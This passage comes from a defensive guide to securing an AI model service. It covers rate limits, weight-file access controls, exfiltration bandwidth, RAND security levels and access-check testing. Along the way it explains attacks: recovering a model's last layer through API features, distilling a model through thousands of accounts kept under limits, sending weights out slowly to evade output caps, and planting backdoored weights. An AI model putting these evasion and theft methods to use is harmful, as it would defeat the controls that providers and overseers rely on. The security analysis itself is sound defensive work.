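The company should count usage both by key and by organisation. Suppose each of the insurer's three programs has its own key, capped at $150 a day, and the insurer as a whole is capped at $300. A thief with one key then can't spend the whole allowance and stop the other programs. Counting by key works partly because the permission table doesn't let customers create keys. Otherwise a customer could raise its own limit by creating more.

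When a caller fails to authenticate, the gateway can count attempts only by IP address, so it should limit repeated guesses at a key that way. Limiting the law firm's staff by address would work badly because they may all reach the gateway from the same office address.

### The loss of $600,000 at METR

In March 2026, a stolen key cost far more than it should have because nobody had set a limit on it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports that one of its researchers ran AI agents on a rented server outside its systems. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had put a Google login in front of the application, but a fail-open fault silently turned the login off and left the application open to the internet for several days. An attacker took the key and used it for three weeks.

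The credits the attacker used would have been worth about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. Nobody noticed the use partly because free credits had no natural ceiling on spending. METR's ordinary work also uses huge numbers of tokens and produces many spurious rate-limit errors, which its staff had learned to ignore. The dashboard for internal usage didn't show every user the requests that hit a limit. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

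The loss averaged about $28,600 a day over 21 days. A daily cap limits the loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone cancels the key. The table applies this limit to two possible caps and two detection delays, assuming the attacker would have kept spending at the average rate.

| Daily cap | Key cancelled after 3 days | Key cancelled after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | About $86,000 | About $600,000 |
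| $20,000 | At most $60,000 | At most $420,000 |
| $2,000 | At most $6,000 | At most $42,000 |

The $2,000 cap prevents most of the loss even if nobody notices the theft for three weeks, but it might have been unusable for METR, whose large evaluations could well cost more than that in a day. With a $20,000 cap, quick detection matters much more. An organisation with such uneven spending can reduce the conflict between limiting losses and running large evaluations by using separate keys, with a high cap for planned evaluations and a low one for a researcher's experiments. If the provider offers no caps, the organisation can keep the provider's key in its own gateway and give researchers keys whose spending the gateway caps.

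METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and set up monitoring for unusual use. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it and act, but it doesn't interrupt legitimate work. It also needs a threshold that people will take seriously, since METR's staff were already ignoring many error messages.

A tight cap is easier to justify for a small customer with steady use. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small company in Mexico, by its own account, usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February, someone compromised its API key and ran up about $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in roughly two days. Google had not adjusted the bill by early March. The company normally spent about $6 a day, so a cap of $20 a day would rarely have affected its work and would have limited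 the loss to about $40, provided that spending was tallied promptly. At the thief's average pace, each hour of delay would have cost about $1,700 more.

Spending caps don't limit every kind of damage from a stolen key. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A thief who wants the model's help with a crime may need far fewer tokens than one who resells access, and could stay below any cap high enough for the owner's normal use.

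### Recovering one layer of a model

Someone can also try to copy a model by sending it questions. This differs from stealing weight files, since the copier may be a paying customer who uses only the ordinary interface. Limits on use are an obvious defence, because copying usually takes many questions.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a caller can recover actual weights this way. It describes extracting the last layer of two OpenAI models. That layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In one family of open models, it has 32,000 tokens, while *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways. With enough complete sets of scores,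 a caller can work out *h*, which is called the model's width, and then the matrix, except for an unknown transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

The services did not return complete sets of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using two optional features. One reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let callers adjust the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

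| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

At these prices, a spending cap would have done little, since even the strictest cap in the example deployment would allow $4 of spending. A request limit would have been more effective. Extracting ada's layer took fewer than 20 million queries. At 60 requests a minute with a bucket of 60, one account would have needed up to 231 days to send that many, but 1,000 accounts could have done it in about five and a half hours.

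Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many score adjustments the service accepts for any one prompt. To enforce this against a person with several accounts, the provider would have to store and pool all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk. Changing the interface is a more direct fix. The attack costs about ten times as much if a caller can't use both features in the same request, and replacing the adjustable scores with a list of forbidden tokens prevents it. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the flaw.

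The result is more a warning about small features than a way to steal a model. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had recovered. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

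In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Providers object when competitors distill their models without permission, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how competitors get access.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 667 per account. Some of the access came through resellers that run large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and mix requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests.

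Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes a larger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each sent at most about 857 a day. The limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,460 a day, about a hundred times as many.

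A much lower limit, such as 100 exchanges a day per account, would have meant the operators needed about 30,000 accounts to maintain the peak. But that is not far above the size of the network Anthropic had already found in February, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Many ordinary developers would also find such a low limit useless.

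Some copying requires no suspicious accounts. Anthropic reports that resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to other AI companies. The prompts then come from many people asking real questions, and the AI company that buys the conversations never contacts the provider.

Anthropic can reliably count exchanges on its own service. Its claims about who was behind them are harder for outsiders to check because they rest on internal evidence, such as network addresses and details attached to requests. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies in the February account had responded publicly before publication. The attribution doesn't affect the arithmetic on limits, which shows that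 whoever ran these accounts spread the work thinly enough to stay far below a normal limit.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure covers only tokens of Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes before its answer. This reasoning is the most valuable material for training an imitator, but a copier could still collect ordinary answers.

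Usage caps are one part of these defences. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the others as controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, account bans, and charges for blocked requests. The controls on moving reasoning resemble the ownership check on stored conversations, because they depend on where an item belongs, not on how many requests have been made. The public figures don't show how much of the reduction came from each measure. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

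### Finding accounts that work together

If a provider could tell which accounts belonged to one operator, it could apply one shared rate limit to them, and 1,000 accounts would get no more capacity than one account. Anthropic looked for links such as shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. The content of requests also helps. One request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

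The speed of detection matters as well as its accuracy. Clubic reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins. At the peak rate of the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, two hours would still yield about 250,000 exchanges. That is more than the 150,000 or so that Anthropic counted for the whole DeepSeek campaign, though far less than 151 million.

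There is little independent research on this problem, partly because providers don't publish examples of confirmed abuse. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, therefore simulated a model service, including campaigns that used several accounts, and trained a detector to classify each user's session as harmless or malicious. Lee scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02 here, because about 2 per cent of the sessions were malicious.

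The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which Lee knew because he had created the data. The same detector scored 0.313 against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a real security team would have. The difference came from the labels, so a team that can't be sure which accounts were malicious might reject a good detector or trust a bad one. The higher score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against real attackers, who don't follow the rules of a simulation and who change their behaviour after a ban.

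Lee also left out campaigns that combine several kinds of attack across accounts, because a detector that checks one session at a time can't detect activity spread across a group of accounts. That gap matters for distillation, where each session may look harmless.

When abuse is rare, most of the requests a detector flags can be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, the lowest rate Lee considers plausible. A detector that catches all 100 malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If 5 per cent of requests are malicious, the top of Lee's range, the same detector catches 50,000 and wrongly flags 950. A provider should therefore know roughly how common abuse is before it lets a detector ban accounts automatically.

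The example deployment avoids most of this difficulty because its two customers, both with signed contracts, can't open a thousand accounts. A public service that lets strangers sign up has to check them before it issues keys, and Anthropic has tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters used most, such as education and start-up accounts. A rate limit only caps the harm a caller can do once the gateway has let them in, so it can't replace sign-up checks or the permission checks that follow.

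### What limits cost heavy users

The users most likely to hit a limit are thieves, people trying to copy the model, and the service's biggest customers. A severe storm might bring the insurer ten times its usual number of claims, and a cap based on an ordinary week would then stop its program when it is most needed. Researchers who test models may also hit limits, because they send many similar prompts and can look much like someone collecting training data.

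Anthropic's measures show some of these drawbacks. According to Clubic, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September, even if the user was legitimate and received no answer. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent. If that figure applies to individual requests, a developer who sends 20,000 a day could have up to 20 of them wrongly blocked. Some developers have also had to change programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic offers a temporary setting that drops the affected reasoning, but warns on its help page that the setting can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic also loses money, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

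The company in the example deployment can make its limits less disruptive by warning the insurer at 50 and 80 per cent of the daily cap and telling a refused program how long to wait before trying again. It can also queue work that isn't urgent until chips are free. For a storm or a planned test, an administrator can raise the cap until a fixed date, after confirming the request with a known contact at the insurer. The insurer's own key shouldn't be able to raise the cap, because a thief who had copied the key could then remove the limit.

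## Restricting access to stored weights

Rate limits and spending caps have no effect on someone who copies the weight files from a disk. To protect the files, the company has to know where every copy is, decide which programs need access, and make the copies hard to move off its network.

### Where the copies are

A company that trains and serves a model soon has many copies of the model's weights. The table lists where these copies are usually stored, which programs need each one, and one way the access check could fail there.

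| Copy | Who reads it | Who writes it | Example of a failure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints, saved at intervals during training | Training and testing programs | Training program | A researcher shares the folder with all staff to save time | CWE-732 |
| Model registry, the catalogue of approved versions | Release program | Release program, after approval | The registry sends any version to any employee who has logged in | CWE-862 |
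| Object storage, a service for large files | Inference server | Release program | An administrator gives every employee's login read access | CWE-732 |
| Server disks | Inference server | Program that fetches new versions | The installer lets every account on the machine change the files | CWE-276 |
| Server and chip memory | Inference server | Inference server | A debugging function sends the memory's contents to any logged-in caller | CWE-862 |
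| Download caches, which save servers from fetching the same file twice | Inference servers | Caching program | The cache checks callers against an old list of permissions | CWE-863 |
| Backups | Restore program, after approval | Backup program | The backup folder admits everyone who runs any backup | CWE-732 |
| Adapters | Inference server, and the customer who owns the adapter | Fine-tuning program | The server checks the customer's role but not who owns the adapter | CWE-863, or its child CWE-639 |
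| Partners' machines | The partner's inference server | The company's release program | The partner makes any of these mistakes | Depends on the mistake |

The labels in the table describe types of failure rather than storage locations, and any of these copies could fail in another way. For example, none of the weaknesses in the table covers someone carrying a disk out of the building. MITRE has a separate class for that, CWE-1263 (Improper Physical Access Control), directly beneath CWE-284.

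The most dangerous copy of a model's weights is often an unlisted one, because nobody has restricted access to it. In a report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists extra, less secure copies as one route to theft. For companies with modest security needs, RAND allows researchers to make untracked copies, provided the company blocks or regularly searches for any that break its rules. For stronger protection, it recommends keeping the weights only in a few centrally managed places. A company can search by computing a fingerprint of each large file, a short value derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the fingerprints of its known weights, but this will miss compressed or encrypted copies.

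### Running a model without reading its files

Customers, support engineers and researchers who test the model all need access to a server that runs it, but most of them never need the weight files. Permission to run the model should therefore never include permission to read those files. Once an employee has copied them, the company can't recall the copy the way it can cancel a key that a customer misuses.

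A company can easily combine permission to use a model with permission to read its weights by accident. If an employee tests the model by starting the inference program from their own login, that login must be able to read the weight files. The company should instead run a test server that has its own identity and let the employee send prompts to it.

OpenAI described the same separation around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report. It gave third parties access to its most capable models through an interface to keep control of the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement is too old and general to be more than weak evidence of OpenAI's present controls.

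Some researchers need more than prompts and answers, because they study the numbers inside the model or train it further. RAND regards ordinary read access as too easy to abuse, even for authorised staff, once a company has to guard against insiders. It suggests three other ways to work with the weights:

- The security team approves a small set of functions that are hard to misuse. One might accept text and return text, while others support fine-tuning without revealing the weights.
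- Researchers run whatever code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Approving functions requires care because one that looks harmless can expose all the weights. A function that returns one chosen weight reveals almost nothing each time, but a program can call it for every weight. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that accepts any loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's output is. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models need full read access, so limiting access to approved functions slows some research.

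RAND suggests keeping the limited server's total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. That adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes (GB) a year, or 0.35 per cent of a model that occupies one terabyte (TB, or 1,000 GB). But RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, the output would be 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the same model. A thief is unlikely to control all 50 accounts for months, but a company that wants to stay below 1 per cent has to cap the total output as well as each account's.

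### Why write access matters as much

Someone who can write to the weight files can harm every user of the model without stealing anything. They could replace the weights with a version trained to misbehave when given a specific phrase, and the inference server would load it at the next restart. Ordinary tests could easily miss the misbehavior.

Write access can also lead to read access. If the server accepts model files that contain code, someone who can replace a file can run a program on the server that copies the original weights. Permission to edit the server's code or settings carries the same risk. RAND therefore applies its rules for handling the weights to any code that can reach them and any settings that affect their security.

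A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) classes both the theft and the deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents.

In the example deployment, only the release program should be able to write to the live weights, and it should add new versions without changing old ones. When the company approves a version, a separate approval service can sign the files' fingerprint with a key that the release program doesn't have. The inference server recomputes the fingerprint before it loads the files, and stops if the result doesn't match the signed one. This check catches changes made in storage or on the server's disk, but not changes made to a training checkpoint before signing or in memory after loading.

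A company can also check whether a model's output comes from a specific set of weights. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that it has built a prototype that does this on its live service. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. By 19 October 2026 the signatures had caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. One harmless fault is weak evidence that the method would catch a deliberate change, but the check covers the model's output, which a fingerprint on a stored file can't.

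### Controls on the files

Each program that handles the weights should have its own identity with only the permissions it needs. The inference server can read the current version, and the backup program can add copies to the backup store but can't alter the live files. An intruder who takes over the backup program therefore can't replace the model that customers use. For CWE-284, MITRE similarly advises dividing a system into compartments and keeping sensitive data from crossing their boundaries. Separate identities don't stop an intruder on the inference server from reading the weights, because the server needs that access to run the model.

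A short-lived download link lets a new server fetch the weights from storage without a lasting credential. The storage service signs a web address that specifies one file, one operation and an expiry time, and checks the signature when a program uses the address. A thief who finds the link in a log after it expires cannot use it to start a download, but until then it works for anyone who has it. Some storage services check the time only when a download begins, so a long transfer can continue after the link has expired.

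People occasionally need the files too, for instance to set up a new data centre. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system for approving such access, in which an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The access ends automatically after a limited time. This prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's account, from reaching the weights alone. It doesn't stop two people who cooperate, or one person whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

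Two-person approval also fails if someone can bypass it. RAND warns against override functions and tools that access the weight files directly. At its higher security levels, it recommends delaying changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an attacker with access to several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight, before anyone else saw it.

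Encryption protects copies of the weights taken without the key. The company encrypts the files and keeps the key in a separate key service, which releases it only to the inference server. Someone who steals a disk or backup then can't read the weights, nor can a storage administrator who copies the files. Encryption adds little if that administrator can also request the key. Its protection also ends once the server decrypts the weights into memory, where an intruder who controls the server may be able to copy them.

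Confidential computing closes part of that gap. The processor runs the model in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, even with administrator access, and the hardware keeps the data encrypted while the model uses it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running there, so the key service can refuse to release the key to any other program. RAND asks for a stricter design in which the key originates inside the protected area and never leaves it. The area would run only signed, audited code, which would return only the model's answer.

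Flaws in the approved code or in the hardware could still expose the weights. In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing on AI chips too immature for production and found that existing versions didn't protect against physical attacks, though its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was a strategic next step. That assessment is more than two years old, so a buyer should ask the supplier whether the current product protects the AI chips as well as the main processor, and whether it resists an attacker who can open the machine.

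Logs can reveal a copy in progress and show later who made it, but they don't stop the theft. In the company's review, the copied adapter had to stay unlabelled partly because the storage log didn't record the login. A useful log entry contains the identity, the file, the number of bytes and the time, and nobody who can read the weights should be able to edit the entry. A log of file reads misses a copy taken from the server's memory, because the server opened the file long before. The company can also leave a decoy, such as a fake weight file that no employee has a reason to open, and raise an alarm when someone reads it. RAND recommends decoys but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

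### How long a copy takes to leave

Limiting outbound traffic can help even after an intruder has taken over the server, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the files occupy 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits.

Time = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

A full copy takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). If a token takes four bytes, the slower connection can still carry about 312,000 tokens a second, though the formatting around each answer reduces that considerably.

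A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, which halves the size of the example files. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, built from specialised parts, only some of which process each token. RAND thinks that part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. To allow for further tricks, it advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

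| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| All weights, four bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of the weights, four bits each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| A tenth of the original size | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

Sending the weights over several routes at once also shortens the time. If ten servers each have a limit of 10 Mbit/s, together they can send the terabyte in 22 hours. The company should therefore limit the total traffic leaving the protected network, including traffic from backup programs, log collectors and administrators' remote connections. This limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

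How much a thief gets also depends on how quickly the company notices and responds. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief can send 108 GB in a day, which is about a fifth of the four-bit copy but most of the 125 GB portion. If the company needs a full day to notice and respond, a limit of 1 Mbit/s would reduce the loss to about 11 GB, provided the company's normal traffic fits within that limit.

A thief can stay below the limit by sending the weights slowly. At a tenth of the permitted 10 Mbit/s, the four-bit copy takes about 46 days, and the extra traffic may look ordinary on any given day. The company should therefore also add up what it sends to each destination over weeks. Disguising the weights as model answers might hide them from someone reading the traffic, but they would still count towards a limit on total bytes.

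RAND suggests a far lower cap for weights that must withstand state-backed attackers. Hardware would limit the total output from the protected area each year to a set share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. For the 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 400 four-byte tokens a second, which is much less than a large public service needs. RAND says the threshold needs further research, and its experts argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

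### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's report is the origin of the numbered security levels that people now use to discuss how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted these into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
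- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, including copying a model through queries
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- gaining physical access
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

File permissions help against only some of these ways to steal weights. They can close off a forgotten copy, but they can't stop an administrator who takes a bribe. RAND points out that a spy can also approach an employee who believes the company should be more open, pretend to share that aim, and ask for help with it. Spending more on software security wouldn't close that gap, because each group of attacks gives a thief a separate way in.

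RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to attackers of increasing ability. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access for relevant staff only, a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, checks for stray copies |
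| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No ordinary read access, approval by several people for each full copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof hardware, eight independent layers |

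At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with them on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on an output-limited server. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The lower levels are a better guide than the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It also says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a supplier that claims to meet SL3 should list the measures it has in place.

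SL2 is a reasonable minimum for the company in the example deployment, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. The company should therefore add SL3's restrictions on reading and copying weights, which it could do without adopting SL3's hourly sweeps of the building for intruders.

RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model. It describes 44 attack routes and considers these insights harder to protect than weights because more people and systems hold them.

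### Anthropic's claims and outside checks

Anthropic adopted a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported more than 100 new security controls, including two-person approval, extra reviews of code changes, and software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers.

They also include limits on outbound traffic, which Anthropic called preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's system. The limits were therefore not yet that strict in May 2025. Anthropic didn't publish the permitted rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude.

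ASL-3 covers a narrower set of attackers than RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic says ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process weights. These are the people best placed to copy the files. Two-person approval restricts them too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole protects against them. SL3 covers disgruntled employees without excluding this group, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

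Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval, logging and simulated attacks. These controls matter because a partner's staff may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification is good evidence that auditors examined how the company manages security, but weaker evidence that a determined thief couldn't copy the weights. Anthropic also says that outside auditors reviewed its early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, and that it hires experts to attack its systems. Anthropic's report omits their detailed findings, so readers can't judge how well the controls performed. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external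 review of its Risk Reports, which could make later claims easier to assess.

Anthropic's newer plans suggest that it considers the work unfinished. In its roadmap, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It also planned to deploy some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It hadn't focused on giving the prototypes matching physical security, and that month it added goals for protecting its data centres.

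### Leaks and exposures

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023 to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, a copy was online for anyone to download. The most likely source is someone who had received the files with permission. If so, a correct permission check on every download would not have prevented the leak, because such a check can't restrict what approved recipients do with the files afterwards.

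A company that gives out weights can make tiny changes to each recipient's copy so that it can trace a leaked one. The threat of being traced may discourage a careless recipient, but tracing a leak doesn't recover the files, and further training might remove the changes. If the recipient only needs to use the model, the company can provide access through a service instead of handing over the weights.

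Two security failures at Anthropic in 2026 exposed material other than model weights. In late March, security researchers found that anyone with the right web addresses could open nearly 3,000 unpublished items linked to the company website's content system, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The items included a draft blog post, and the article doesn't mention weights.

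The other failure appears to be the vendor incident involving Claude Mythos Preview. The first reports left its cause unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic closed it on the day it confirmed the problem. Anthropic says that nobody took any weights. The key let the contractors run the models but not read the weight files, so they could no longer use the models once the route was closed.

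Neither case is a confirmed theft of weights, but public reports are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

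## Testing the access checks

METR's researcher had put a login in front of an application, and a fault turned the login off without anyone noticing. Any control in the example deployment could fail the same way. To find out whether one has, a tester has to send requests that the system should refuse and confirm that it refuses them.

### From the permission table to 78 tests

The permission table covers four kinds of caller and twelve operations, which gives 48 tests. In each one, the tester logs in as one kind of caller, attempts one operation and compares the result with the table. The server should refuse 27 of these requests and allow 21.

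Those tests don't show whether one customer can reach another's data, because both customers have the same role. Five kinds of object belong to a customer: conversations, uploaded files, adapters, keys and usage logs. The tester, acting as the insurer, tries to read, change and delete one of the law firm's objects of each kind, then does the same as the law firm with the insurer's objects. The server should refuse all 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 attempts, which bring the total to 78 tests.

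The tester therefore expects a refusal in 57 of the 78 tests. Developers usually test whether features work, but a server with no permission checks would pass the 21 tests in which access should be allowed. Those 21 are still needed, because a server that refused everyone would pass the other 57. According to *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025), most automated tests of web interfaces check functions and don't check whether a user can access other users' objects.

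Testers who do check access often try only to read another user's object. In *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, Kaur (2026) classified 84 confirmed cases from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In 39 of them (46 per cent), the caller could change or delete someone else's object or trigger an action on it. The sample covers only companies that publish such reports, and it favours popular ones, so the share may differ elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to test changing, deleting and triggering actions as well as reading. In two cases the server accepted a new owner's name from the caller, so the tests for changing an object should include an attempt to change its owner.

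The 78 tests are a minimum. Five entries for the company's staff have a condition, such as "with a ticket" or "approved models", and each needs a second test in which the condition isn't met. Customers may run only their own adapters, so each customer should also try to run the other's.

### Recognising a refusal

Barach (2026) points out in *AuthProbe* that a forbidden request can look exactly like a legitimate one. Only the sender's identity makes it forbidden, so a scanner with a single login can't distinguish the two. Barach's scanner, which uses at least two identities, found every cross-user read he had planted in an artificial recruitment service and raised no false alarms on a repaired version. This shows that the method works on a small, known target, which is much easier to scan than a real service.

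The company should create two test tenants with invented data and put a unique phrase in each object. If a phrase from one tenant's data appears in a reply to the other tenant, the test has failed, whatever else the reply contains.

After attempting a change or deletion, the tester has to check the object itself, because the application's reply may be wrong. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah et al., 2025) describes a WordPress plugin that reported success when it had changed nothing, and a staff-management program that answered an unauthorised deletion with only a redirect to another page. The paper's tool monitors the commands that an application sends to its database. It found 16 of 17 known flaws in PHP applications, and 26 new ones.

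### Through the gateway and around it

The tester should run all 78 tests through the gateway, then repeat them against the inference server's address to check whether a caller can bypass the gateway. The server should refuse every direct request from an ordinary machine, including the 21 that the gateway allows. Of the 156 tests, 135 should end in a refusal.

When a connection is blocked, a tester can't tell whether the system behind it is missing an access check. Some operations, such as deleting a model, need a role check in both the gateway and the inference server. To test the server's check, the tester connects from the gateway's machine with the gateway's certificate, passes on a customer's identity, and requests the deletion. If the server deletes the model, its role check is missing. The conversation store needs a separate test of the same kind, because the inference server doesn't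 hold the conversations.

### Changes and failures

A server can pass all the earlier tests and still accept a key after the company cancels it. The next tests therefore make a change, such as cancelling a key, and then repeat a request that worked before the change.

| What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cancels a key | The gateway refuses it within the promised time |
| Makes an administrator a support engineer | The person loses administrator operations, even with an old token |
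| Closes a support ticket | The engineer can no longer open that customer's conversations |
| Deletes an account and creates another with the same name | The old token fails, and the new account sees none of the old data |
| Disconnects the identity service | Nobody new gets in, and existing tokens still expire on time |
| Removes the setting that names the key file | The server stops with an error instead of starting without authentication |
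| Makes the permission table unreadable | The server refuses every request that needs a permission |

If the gateway caches successful checks for five minutes, the tester should retry the cancelled key every 30 seconds and record when it stops working. An old token is a common cause of failure in the second test. If the token contains the role and the server relies on it, the former administrator keeps the role until the token expires.

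Five of Kaur's 84 cases depended on a change in an object's state. In one, a post on an Automattic service had become private, but a timeline still returned its text. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but a test that never changes an object's state would have missed all of them.

The company should run these tests on a separate copy of the deployment, because disconnecting the identity service would lock out real customers. The copy needs the same settings as the live service, or the results will be weak evidence of how the live service behaves.

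### Limits and weight files

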